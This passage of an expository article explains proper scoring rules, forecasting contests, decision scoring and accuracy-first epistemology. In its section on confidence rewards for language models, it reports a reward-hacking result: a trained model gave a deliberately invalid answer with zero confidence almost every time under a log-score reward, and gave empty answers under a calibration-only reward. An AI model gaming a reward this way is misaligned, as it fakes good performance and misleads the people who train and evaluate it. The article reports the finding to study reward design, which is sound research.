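Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. The score therefore also works for several quantities at once, such as wind speeds at two sites. With one quantity and β = 1, it is the CRPS. At β = 2, it reduces to the squared error of the forecast's mean, which is proper but not strictly proper.

### Whether near misses should count

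Bernardo's argument for locality concerned scientific reports. Once we know the true value of a quantity, it seems odd to judge a report by how it divided the remaining probability among false values. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a more practical case. He calls a score "implausible" if, for any ratio r above 1, some forecast can give the outcome r times as much density as its rival and still get the worse score. This never happens with the log score, but Du shows that the energy, density power and spherical families are all implausible.

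A version of his example for the CRPS compares two forecasts of tonight's temperature. The first spreads its probability evenly over the ranges from −1.5 to −0.5 °C and from 0.5 to 1.5 °C. The second is the same forecast shifted one degree warmer, to −0.5 to 0.5 °C and 1.5 to 2.5 °C. The temperature turns out to be 0 °C. The first forecast gave no probability to temperatures within half a degree of 0 °C, while the second gave them half. Yet the first gets the better (lower) CRPS, 0.417 against 0.542, because 0 °C is its median. For any given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the median, even if the forecast gave no probability to values there.

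The usual claim that the CRPS rewards probability near the outcome therefore needs qualifying. If a forecaster moves probability towards the outcome without crossing it, the CRPS never gets worse. But the second temperature forecast had more probability both very close to 0 °C and far away, and the CRPS adds up both effects. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein showed in 1970 that the ranked probability score is sensitive to distance, but Du points out that he acknowledged his definition of distance was restrictive.

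The first forecast's win is defensible if larger errors are worse, since it was never more than 1.5 degrees out. The result is harder to defend in an example that Du gives for the quadratic score. One forecast is normal with mean −3 °C and standard deviation 0.5, and the other is normal with mean 3 °C and standard deviation 1. If the temperature is −4.2 °C, the forecast centred on −3 °C was closer and gave the outcome vastly more density, but its quadratic score is worse, at 0.47 against 0.28. Both densities at −4.2 °C are small, so the scores depend mostly on the penalty for concentration, which is larger for the forecast centred on −3 °C because it is narrower.

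Du's criterion is weaker than locality. For a finite list of outcomes, adding a small multiple of the Brier score to the log score makes a non-local score that meets the criterion, because the Brier part is bounded and a large enough difference in log score always outweighs it. His examples therefore count against the scores he tested, but they don't establish that a score has to be local.

He also argues from what a difference in log score means. If one forecaster's log score, calculated with logarithms to base 2, is better by 1 on average, then that forecaster typically gave the outcomes twice as much probability. The difference can also be interpreted in terms of gambling. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from one forecast, and a gambler divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities in another. If the gambler's forecast has the better expected log score,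 the gambler's fortune can be expected to grow at the bookmaker's expense, even if the bookmaker's forecast has the better CRPS.

Most people use forecasts to make decisions rather than to bet on every outcome. Parry and colleagues describe how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper score by finding the action that would be best if the forecast were right, then scoring the forecast by the loss that action leads to. Suppose a reservoir manager prepares for a certain amount of rain and loses the same amount for each millimetre of error in either direction. The best action is to prepare for the median, and the score is the distance from the median to the actual rainfall. If a shortage instead causes nine times the loss of an equal surplus, the best action is to prepare for a high quantile. Both scores depend on distance because larger errors have worse consequences for the manager.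 Averaging the losses over all such ratios of shortage loss to surplus loss gives the CRPS, up to a constant factor.

Du's last argument is that the difference between two forecasts' log scores stays the same whether they predict wind speed or its cube, which determines wind power. In one of his examples, however, the CRPS ranks two forecasts in opposite orders on the two scales whenever the wind speed is between 11.5 and about 11.9. This is awkward if the aim is to measure knowledge, since the forecasts contain the same information on either scale. An electricity trader, though, may want the ranking to depend on errors in power. Changing units, such as from knots to kilometres per hour, doesn't affect CRPS rankings.

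The CRPS also has a practical advantage when weather services issue an ensemble, as they often do. An ensemble is a set of simulations from slightly different starting conditions. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS can score an ensemble directly, whereas the log score requires converting it into a density first.

### Unlimited penalties

The log score is infinite when the forecast gave the actual outcome probability zero. The uniqueness theorem therefore implies that no proper score can be both local and bounded when there are more than two outcomes. The Brier score for a list of outcomes never exceeds 2, and the spherical score stays between −1 and 0.

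Distance-sensitive scores differ in this respect. The continuous ranked logarithmic score applies the log score, instead of the Brier score, to the yes-or-no question at each threshold:

−∫ log|F(x) + 1{y ≤ x} − 1| dx.

The forecaster described earlier gave probability 0.3 to no rain, 0.4 to 5 mm and 0.3 to 20 mm. If 12 mm falls, the log score is infinite, because the forecast gave that amount no probability. The continuous ranked logarithmic score is 13.1 and the CRPS is 4.6. If 25 mm falls, the continuous ranked logarithmic score is also infinite, because the forecaster was certain that no more than 20 mm would fall. The CRPS is 12.8. It has no upper limit either, but it grows only in proportion to the size of the miss.

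Buchweitz and colleagues report a disagreement about whether infinite penalties are desirable. Riccardo Benedetti argued that they make forecasters think carefully about every possible event, however unlikely. Reinhard Selten objected that forecasters find it difficult to choose very small probabilities and may choose them arbitrarily, just to avoid an infinite loss. Whether a score is bounded also affects which theorems apply to it. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), which extends a method for improving on an existing forecaster's score, covers scores that are bounded or change at a limited rate, but not the log score.

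Selten went further and characterised the quadratic score by four axioms in 1998:

1. Renumbering the outcomes does not change the score.
2. Adding an outcome that the forecast gives probability zero does not change the score when one of the others occurs.
3. The honest report is the unique best one.
4. The regret from reporting P when Q is true equals the regret from reporting Q when P is true.

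Up to rescaling and an added constant, only the quadratic score satisfies all four axioms. The log score fails the fourth, which Selten called neutrality. In the earlier example, reporting 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 has a log regret of 0.0141 nats, but reporting 0.01 when the truth is 0.001 has a regret of only 0.0067. The Brier regret is the same for both mistakes. Selten thought that a score should not favor one theory over another in advance when either might be true. A supporter of the log score can reply that the two mistakes are not equally serious, since the first makes a one-in-a-hundred event look ten times rarer than it is.

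The first axiom excludes distance-sensitivity because renumbering the outcomes destroys their order. The ranked probability score satisfies neutrality and fails only the first axiom. Waghmare and Ziegel prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the proper scores with symmetric regret are exactly the kernel scores. These have the same form as the CRPS but may measure the dissimilarity of two outcomes differently. If all pairs of different outcomes count as equally dissimilar, the kernel score is the Brier score.

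### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

A score with symmetric regret can still penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. Buchweitz and colleagues compared forecasts that have the right centre and shape but are σ times too wide or σ times too narrow. The CRPS regret of the wide forecast is σ times that of the narrow one, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the energy score the ratio is σ^β. For the quadratic score it is 1/σ, so the narrow forecast has the larger regret, and for the spherical score the two regrets are equal.

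The proof for the CRPS uses the symmetry of its regret. Reporting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 gives the same regret as reporting 1 when the truth is 2. Reporting 1 when the truth is 2 is the same as reporting ½ when the truth is 1, except that all distances are doubled, which doubles the regret.

The table gives the regrets for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, when the forecast's standard deviation is 2 or 0.5. The last column shows how the regret changes if both the true and the forecast standard deviations are ten times larger. The scores have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The scaled CRPS is explained below.

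| Score | Twice too wide | Twice too narrow | Effect of tenfold spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.318 | 0.807 | unchanged |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 | × 10 |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 | × 0.1 |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 | × 0.32 |
| Hyvärinen | 0.281 | 4.500 | × 0.01 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.137 | 0.235 | unchanged |

Whether the log score penalises overestimates or underestimates more depends on the distribution family. It penalises forecasts that are too narrow more heavily for the normal, exponential, Laplace and several other common families, forecasts that are too wide more heavily for the inverse gamma family, and both equally for the Cauchy. For the rate of a Poisson distribution, which often describes counts, it penalises overestimates more. If the true rate is 10 cases a week, a forecast of 20 has a log regret of 3.07 nats and a forecast of 5 has a log regret of 1.93 nats.

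If a forecast has the right shape but the wrong location, shifting it too high or too low by the same amount gives the same regret under the CRPS and the energy, quadratic and spherical scores. This also holds for the log score if the distribution is symmetric. In data on Covid-19 deaths, where the forecasts typically had a long upper tail, shifting them down gave better log scores than shifting them up by the same amount.

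Real forecasts seldom have exactly the right shape, so Buchweitz and colleagues also compared summer temperature extremes in 30 climate models with observations. When they replaced spreads that were too wide with ones that were too narrow by the same factor, the average CRPS regret fell for all 30 models. When they instead replaced spreads that were too narrow with ones that were too wide by the same factor, the average log regret fell for all 30.

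These results depend on measuring errors as ratios. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) instead compares probabilities that are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, reports of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same expected Brier score. The more cautious report, 0.6, has the better expected log score, while 0.8 has the better expected spherical score (−0.752 against −0.749, where lower is better). The spherical score therefore treats over- and underconfidence equally when spreads are wrong by the same factor, but favours overconfidence when probabilities are wrong by the same amount. Anyone who wants a score to treat over- and underestimation equally has to say how they measure the error.

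### Forecasts on different scales

The last column of the table matters when someone averages scores over situations that differ in predictability. Suppose rainfall has a standard deviation of 1 mm at a dry station and 10 mm at a wet one, and a forecaster reports twice the true standard deviation at both. The log regret is 0.318 at each station. The CRPS regret is 0.09 mm at the dry station and 0.92 mm at the wet one, so the average CRPS depends mainly on the wet station. With the quadratic score, the dry station has ten times the regret of the wet one.

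Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score locally scale invariant if small errors proportional to the true spread have the same regret whatever that spread is. The log score has this property and the CRPS does not. Their example is a spatial model tested by predicting each measurement from all the others. Predictions are most uncertain at isolated locations, so the average CRPS gives most weight to those locations and least to locations where plenty of data should make accurate prediction possible.

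Dividing each average score by that of a reference forecast is a common remedy, but the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper. Nor can we demand that the score itself, and not just the regret, stays the same at every scale, because it would then have to ignore sharpness. Bolin and Wallin propose the scaled CRPS, which as a loss is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The first term divides the average miss by the forecast's own spread. The second discourages forecasters from reporting a huge spread to make the first term small. The score is proper, locally scale invariant and as easy to compute from an ensemble as the CRPS. It also reverses the asymmetry for normal forecasts (see the table), so a user who adopts it to balance wet and dry stations will also become more lenient towards forecasts that are too wide.

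Sometimes the larger scale should count for more, as in Bolin and Wallin's example of forecasting disease cases in counties of very different sizes. Treating all counties alike would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. By contrast, *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) argues for the log score when robots estimate their own movements, because these estimates can be so precise that distance-sensitive scores become too small to tell them apart.

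### Outliers and chosen regions

A score is robust if a single extreme observation cannot dominate the average. For a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, moving the observation from 0 to 10 raises the log score by 50, the CRPS by 9.2 and the quadratic score by only 0.8. Moving it further out raises the log score and the CRPS without limit, but the quadratic score stays close to ∫p(x)²dx. The density power score also has an upper limit for any α above 1, and it becomes more like the log score as α approaches 1.

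Whether this is desirable depends on what the outlier is. If a gauge has malfunctioned, a robust score prevents the faulty reading from deciding the result. If the reading is a real flood, the same score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave it a small chance from one who gave it almost none. The quadratic score's odd result at −4.2 °C has the same cause.

King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, reports Bolin and Wallin's finding that the log score and the scaled CRPS often lack robustness. Bolin and Wallin constructed a robust version of the scaled CRPS, but it is no longer locally scale invariant in the strict sense, and they conjecture that no score can have both properties. This conflict remains unproved, unlike the one between locality and distance-sensitivity.

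A user may also care mainly about one region, such as heavy rain. It is tempting to multiply the log score by a weight w(y) that is 1 when more than 20 mm falls and 0 otherwise. The forecaster then loses nothing on other days and does best to put all probability above 20 mm. The CRPS allows a simpler solution, because the weight can go inside the integral:

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

This threshold-weighted CRPS is proper for any non-negative weight. The log score needs a second term, as in the censored likelihood score:

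−w(y) log p(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫w(x)p(x)dx).

With the 20 mm weight, this score is the ordinary log score above the threshold and treats everything below it as a single outcome. *Local Estimation of a Multivariate Density and its Derivatives* (2018) describes Hajo Holzmann and Bernhard Klar's general method for adapting other proper scores to a chosen region. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) combines an emphasis on extremes with Bolin and Wallin's treatment of scale.

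If the weight is zero below 20 mm, two forecasts that agree above that threshold get the same score however much they differ below it. The score is then proper but not strictly proper, and a forecaster has no incentive to report honestly about light rain. A small positive weight below 20 mm makes the threshold-weighted CRPS strictly proper again.

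## Combined, undisclosed and competitive scoring

No score has every property users have asked for, so a client may want to use several at once. For example, a weather service could add the log score to the CRPS, so that forecasters are penalized both for giving the actual rainfall a low density and for placing probability far from it. Adding scores never gives a forecaster with a settled belief a reason to misreport. Other combinations do give forecasters a reason to misreport, including some that are common in forecasting contests.

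### Sums of scores and secret scores

Let S₁ and S₂ be proper scores with positive weights w₁ and w₂. For a forecaster who believes Q, any report P satisfies

w₁S₁(P, Q) + w₂S₂(P, Q) ≥ w₁S₁(Q, Q) + w₂S₂(Q, Q),

because each term on the left is at least as large as its counterpart on the right. If S₁ is strictly proper, its term is strictly larger whenever P differs from Q, so the sum is strictly proper even if S₂ is not.

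The same two-line argument applies when the client draws the score at random and keeps it secret. If the client uses S₁ with probability w₁ and S₂ with probability w₂, the forecaster's expected loss is this weighted sum. The forecaster doesn't need to know the probabilities or which scores are on the list, only that every score on it is strictly proper and that the draw does not depend on the report or the weather.

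Suppose a client uses the Brier score on wet days and the log score on dry days. Both scores are strictly proper, but a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 does best to report about 0.54, because the log score penalizes mistakes on dry days more heavily. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) discusses the related case of a proper score multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. The product is improper unless the weight is constant, and the forecaster does best to multiply the probability of each outcome by its weight and rescale the results to sum to 1. If a client scores every wet day but only half of the dry days, the weights turn 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.7 and 0.15, and the best report is about 0.82.

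### Undisclosed scores for point forecasts

Keeping the scoring rule secret does much more harm when the client asks for a single figure. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for "some" point forecast and then evaluating it with "some" score is "not a meaningful endeavor". He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows how the simulation works and reports each day's true mean. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05.

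| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **14,000** | 19.24 |
| Statistician told the score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three forecasters, the statistician wins only under squared error, despite knowing all that can be known about the next day's price. In the last row, the statistician learns the score in advance and adapts the forecast to it. If the mean for the day is σ², the best forecast is σ² under squared error, about 0.46σ² under absolute error and about 2.37σ² when the error is measured as a share of the forecast. When the error is measured as a share of the outcome, the best forecast is as close to zero as possible.

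Gneiting offers two remedies. The client can disclose the score beforehand, or name the functional and then use a score that is consistent for it, meaning that the named functional minimises the expected score. The second remedy still lets the client keep the exact score secret, because Gneiting proves that any weighted mixture of scores consistent for the same functional is also consistent for it.

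A mixture of scores for different functionals has no such guarantee. The earlier rainfall forecast has a mean of 8 mm and a median of 5 mm. If the client tosses a coin to choose between squared and absolute error, the best answer is 7.8 mm, which is neither the mean nor the median. If the client measures rain in centimetres, the best answer becomes 6 mm, because the change of units shrinks squared errors more than absolute ones.

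Someone who asks for a full predictive distribution has already specified what they want, and every strictly proper score is consistent with that request. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) nevertheless applies Gneiting's argument to distributions. It says that a modeller who does not know the score may weight errors wrongly, for example in the tails, especially when data are limited. This is compatible with the result about secret scores, because the modeller is still looking for a distribution and has to decide which errors to avoid first, a decision that a forecaster with a settled belief does not face.

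### Paying for the better score, or for passing a threshold

Suppose the client calculates two scores after the event and counts only the smaller loss. One is the log score with logarithms to base 2, and the other is four times the Brier score, so a report of 0.5 always gives a loss of 1 under both. A forecaster who thinks that rain and no rain are equally likely can expect a smaller loss by reporting a 0.575 probability of rain instead of 0.5. The loss is then 0.72 on a wet day, when the Brier part is smaller, and 1.23 on a dry day, when the log part is smaller, for an average of 0.98. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 should report about 0.72 under this scheme, and about 0.65 if the client counts the larger loss instead.

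Honesty fails here because the outcome decides which score counts. If forecasters choose one of the two scores before the event, they can't gain by misreporting, since an honest report minimises the expected loss under whichever score they choose. The forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.84 under the Brier version and 0.88 under the other score, so would choose the Brier version and report 0.7.

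Thresholds also distort reports. If the client pays a bonus for any Brier score below 0.05, an honest report of 0.7 never earns it, because the score is 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one. A report of 0.8 earns the bonus whenever it rains.

Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general repair. Given a report P, the client works out which report would have been best for someone who believed P, and scores that one instead. The forecaster then gains nothing by misreporting, because the client has already made any strategic adjustment. With the bonus, a report of 0.7 would count as, say, 0.8 and earn the bonus whenever it rained. Every other report above 0.5 would be treated the same way, so the repaired score is proper but not strictly proper.

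The repair works better when each belief has its own best report. Under the cubed error |p − y|³, a forecaster who believes 0.7 should report about 0.60, and no other belief leads to that report, so the repaired score is strictly proper. Some scores have no best report, such as the squared error of the forecast's mean divided by the forecast's variance, which a forecaster can always reduce by announcing a larger variance.

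### Contests with one winner

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observe that organisations rarely pay forecasters according to a proper scoring rule outside experimental laboratories. Most run contests and reward the top-ranked forecasters. A single large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and costs less to administer. But contestants then try to outscore each other rather than simply get a good score.

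Suppose two forecasters both believe that rain has probability 0.7, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie, and a fair coin toss decides the winner. If one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster wins whenever it rains. This raises their chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 but worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

The rival can reply with 0.72, and so on. Neither has a reason to stop until both report 1. They then tie again, and a forecaster who retreated to 0.99 would win only on dry days. Another strictly proper score would not help. With a single yes-or-no event, the forecaster whose report was closer to the outcome wins under all of them, so forecasters have the same incentive to exaggerate and make the same dishonest report whichever score is used.

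Forecasters who disagree have similar incentives. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and the other believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so that forecaster sees a 0.2 chance of winning. Reporting above 0.9 raises that chance to 0.8. In 2007, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed a game in which two forecasters want both a good proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that forecasters who care about their relative rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

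Contestants do this in practice. The data science platform Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict games in a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five. Contestants in such a contest submit forecasts that they don't intend to be as accurate as possible, and they spend effort predicting each other. Concern for reputation may have similar effects, as with the rotating members of the Federal Open Market Committee mentioned earlier.

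Exaggeration can help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which forecasters have both shared and private information, and a simple average of their strategic reports is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice and can use honest reports.

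### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly optimal if the reports and outcomes determine the winner. With one yes-or-no event, for example, once the other reports are fixed, a forecaster's report can lead to only four results: winning in every case, winning only if the event happens, winning only if it doesn't, or never winning. Infinitely many reports are possible, so many must lead to the same result, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest one among them.

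Their solution is a lottery. From here on, scores are rewards, so higher is better. Let R be a strictly proper reward between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. With n forecasters, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, gives forecaster i the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average reward of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and always sum to 1. A forecaster cannot influence the other forecasters' rewards, so each does best by maximising the expected value of Rᵢ, which requires an honest report. Attitudes to risk do not matter, as with the earlier payment in chances of a fixed prize. In the rain contest, changing the report from 0.7 to 0.71 against a rival who reports 0.7 now lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.49995, and reporting 1 lowers it to 0.455.

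Giving each forecaster a chance in proportion to their reward would bias reports towards the less likely outcome, because each reward is divided by the sum of the rewards, which differs between wet and dry days. Against a rival who reports 0.7, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would do best to report about 0.625.

The organiser may also want the best forecaster to win. ELF gives the most accurate forecaster a better chance than anyone else, but never more than 2/n, which is 2 per cent with 100 forecasters. A second mechanism, I-ELF, therefore runs a separate lottery for each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent and the forecasters believe they are, honesty remains optimal, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

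The lotteries protect honesty but add so much noise that the contest may need a very large number of events to identify the better forecaster reliably. Suppose that each event has a true probability of 0.7, one forecaster always says 0.7 and a rival always says 0.6. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.01, so the better forecaster wins each lottery with probability 0.505. The contest needs roughly 27,000 events before that forecaster wins the prize with probability 0.95. If both forecasters still gave these reports in an ordinary contest, adding up their Brier scores would reach the same probability with about 230 events.

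The organiser still has to choose a score, because proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is more accurate. The log score can't be used, because its penalties are unlimited and rewards in ELF's lottery must lie between 0 and 1. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest with strict incentives for honesty can always give the better chance of winning to the forecaster with the better expected log score.

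### Rewarding a correct answer and an honest confidence

A student who answers a question and says how likely the answer is to be right makes a forecast about their own choice. The same is true of a language model that states its confidence. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and the model has no incentive to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

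c − (q − c)².

Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0 avoids any penalty from the second term, but it does not maximize the expected reward. Suppose that the chosen answer is right with probability p. The best confidence to state is q = p, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

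Replacing the Brier score with the log score preserves the incentive to be honest about confidence but not the incentive to answer well. The expected reward becomes p minus the entropy:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
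| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong is better than giving one that has an even chance of being right. A model that can always find an answer that is certain to be wrong should make a genuine attempt only when it is at least 65 per cent sure of being right.

In general, if a correct answer earns λ, the model's expected reward is λp − H(p), where H is the concave curve described earlier. This reward never falls as p rises if the slope of H never exceeds λ. For the Brier score the slope is 1 − 2p, so λ = 1 is just enough. Brier's original formula is twice as large, so with λ = 1 the expected reward becomes 2p² − p. An answer that is certain to be wrong then scores better on average than one whose chance of being correct is between 0 and 1/2. Doubling the score therefore changes which answer the model should give, though it makes no difference when people only compare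 forecasts.

For the log score, the slope grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ meets the condition. Damani and colleagues conclude that the score has to be bounded. In practice, a large λ would limit the problem to very unlikely answers. With λ = 10, an answer that is certain to be wrong beats only answers with less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have to be uncertain. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

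| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the average gap was still large, at 0.21. It was also smaller on HotpotQA with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

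The model trained with the log score did slightly worse on HotpotQA, but it did not start giving deliberately wrong answers. It did start giving them in a simpler task, where it saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure. It gave this invalid answer almost every time, so it had zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4 per cent right, with a calibration error of 0.02. The exploit was unusually easy to find in this task, since the instructions described it and the model could seldom be 65 per cent sure of an answer. Damani and colleagues suggest that whether a model discovers the exploit depends on the data and the model's size.

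They also tried rewarding only calibration, starting from a model they had already trained to answer correctly. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the calibration reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent and the calibration error was 0.08.

### Advice and forecasts that change the outcome

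The same problem arises whenever an expert recommends an action and predicts its result, and the client follows the recommendation. Suppose a farmer asks which of two crops to plant. The first will bring a profit of either $0 or $10,000, with equal probability. The second will certainly bring $2,000. The farmer wants the higher expected profit and should plant the first. But an expert whose profit prediction is scored with the Brier score, the log score or the CRPS will recommend the second, because its result is perfectly predictable. The farmer can't check what the other crop would have earned, so he can score only the prediction for the recommended crop.

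In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments lead the expert to recommend the best action and predict its outcome honestly. They prove that, apart from extreme cases, such a payment can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the prediction, the expected utility of the recommended action. It cannot strictly reward honesty about, for example, the variance of the profit or the probability of a loss.

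To see why, let F(P) be the reward that an honest expert expects for recommending an action whose outcome has distribution P. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility but F is higher for the first, perhaps because its outcome is easier to predict. A small enough improvement to the second action makes it the better choice for the client without closing the gap in F, so the expert still recommends the first. A payment that always leads to the best recommendation must therefore give the same F to all distributions with the same expected utility.

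The rest of the proof uses the tangent argument from the single-forecaster case. With rewards, F is convex, and each report corresponds to a flat surface that touches F from below. If the surface touches F in the middle of a level stretch, it must touch F along the whole stretch. The expert can therefore report any other distribution with the same expected utility and expect the same reward.

Adding a small accuracy bonus to a share of the profits does not avoid this result. If the expert receives 1 per cent of the farm's profit, a modest bonus will not outweigh the difference between an expected profit of 5 and one of 2. But if two crops have close enough expected profits, even a tiny bonus will lead the expert to favour the more predictable one.

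The payments that do work can be interpreted as the client offering the expert shares in the project at rising prices. An expert who buys shares until the next one costs more than it is worth reveals the expected profit, and then wants the project to do well. In one version, an expert who states an expected profit m receives m shares at a total cost of m²/2. If the actual profit is y, the reward is m·y − m²/2. The expected reward is highest when m is the true expected profit μ, and it is then μ²/2, which is 12.5 for the first crop and 2 for the second. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if there are several experts, none should be able to sell shares short, since a short seller would profit if the project failed.

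Damani and colleagues' reward is a case of this scheme. Because c is either 0 or 1, c − (q − c)² equals 2qc − q², which is twice the payment for shares, with confidence in place of expected profit. An answer is either right or wrong, so its expected utility is its probability of being right, and the reward elicits the whole distribution. The restriction matters only when there are more than two possible outcomes and the recommendation can affect them. For example, if the choice of crop won't change next month's wheat price, the farmer can still use an ordinary proper score for the expert's forecast of that price.

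A public forecast can change the outcome even if nobody asked for advice. Suppose that forecasting a fuel shortage leads people to hoard, so that the true probability of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.5p when the forecaster announces p. Announcing 0.6 is accurate, because the true probability is then 0.6, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. Announcing that a shortage is certain raises the true probability to only 0.8, but it lowers the expected loss to 0.20 because the outcome is more predictable. Under the log score, announcing certainty would risk an infinite loss, and the best announcement is about 0.82. A forecaster who fully understands the situation would therefore report differently under these two strictly proper scores, and neither report would be accurate.

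## Rational belief when accuracy has several measures

So far we have assumed that the forecaster's beliefs are probabilities and asked how to elicit them honestly. Philosophers use the same scores to ask what anyone ought to believe. In accuracy-first epistemology, accuracy is the only basic epistemic value, and the rules of rational belief are supposed to follow from it. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1, and a person's inaccuracy is usually the sum of their credences' scores. If several measures of accuracy are legitimate, the rational beliefs may depend on which measure is used.

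### Credences that do worse whatever happens

Suppose someone has credence 0.2 in a proposition A and 0.6 in its negation. These credences are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability, because they don't add up to 1. Their total Brier score is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 if A is true and 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 if A is false. Credences of 0.3 and 0.7 would score 0.98 and 0.18, so they are more accurate whether or not A is true. One set of credences dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible case.

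James Joyce based an argument for coherence on this fact in 1998. According to *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, Joyce listed properties that any measure of inaccuracy must have and proved that, under every such measure, each incoherent set of credences has an alternative that dominates it. He then added the principle that holding dominated credences is irrational.

In 2009 Joyce argued that the measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives his reasoning. He holds that each coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence. If the measure were not strictly proper, someone with one of these sets would expect another to be at least as accurate and could switch to it without learning anything. The first set would then not be the only rational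 response. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument, and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

Joel Predd and colleagues proved the dominance theorem in its best-known form in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), for measures that add up a strictly proper score for each proposition. Later proofs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, need only a continuous and strictly proper measure. The theorem has two halves:

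- Some coherent set of credences dominates each incoherent set.
- No rival does at least as well as a coherent set in every case.

The second half follows from propriety. Rival credences that were at least as accurate in every case would also be at least as accurate in expectation, but coherent people expect their own credences to be more accurate than any others. Hájek pointed out that the argument needs this half, because being dominated would be no objection to incoherent credences if coherent ones were dominated too.

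The first half has a geometric explanation for the Brier score. If we plot each pair of credences in A and not-A as a point, the coherent pairs lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two perfectly accurate points. The nearest point on this line to (0.2, 0.6) is (0.3, 0.7), which is closer to both ends than (0.2, 0.6) is. Other scores replace ordinary distance with their own regret.

### Planning how to learn

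In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used expected accuracy to justify conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning. Under this rule, someone who learns E should set their new credence in X to their old credence in X and E together, divided by their old credence in E.

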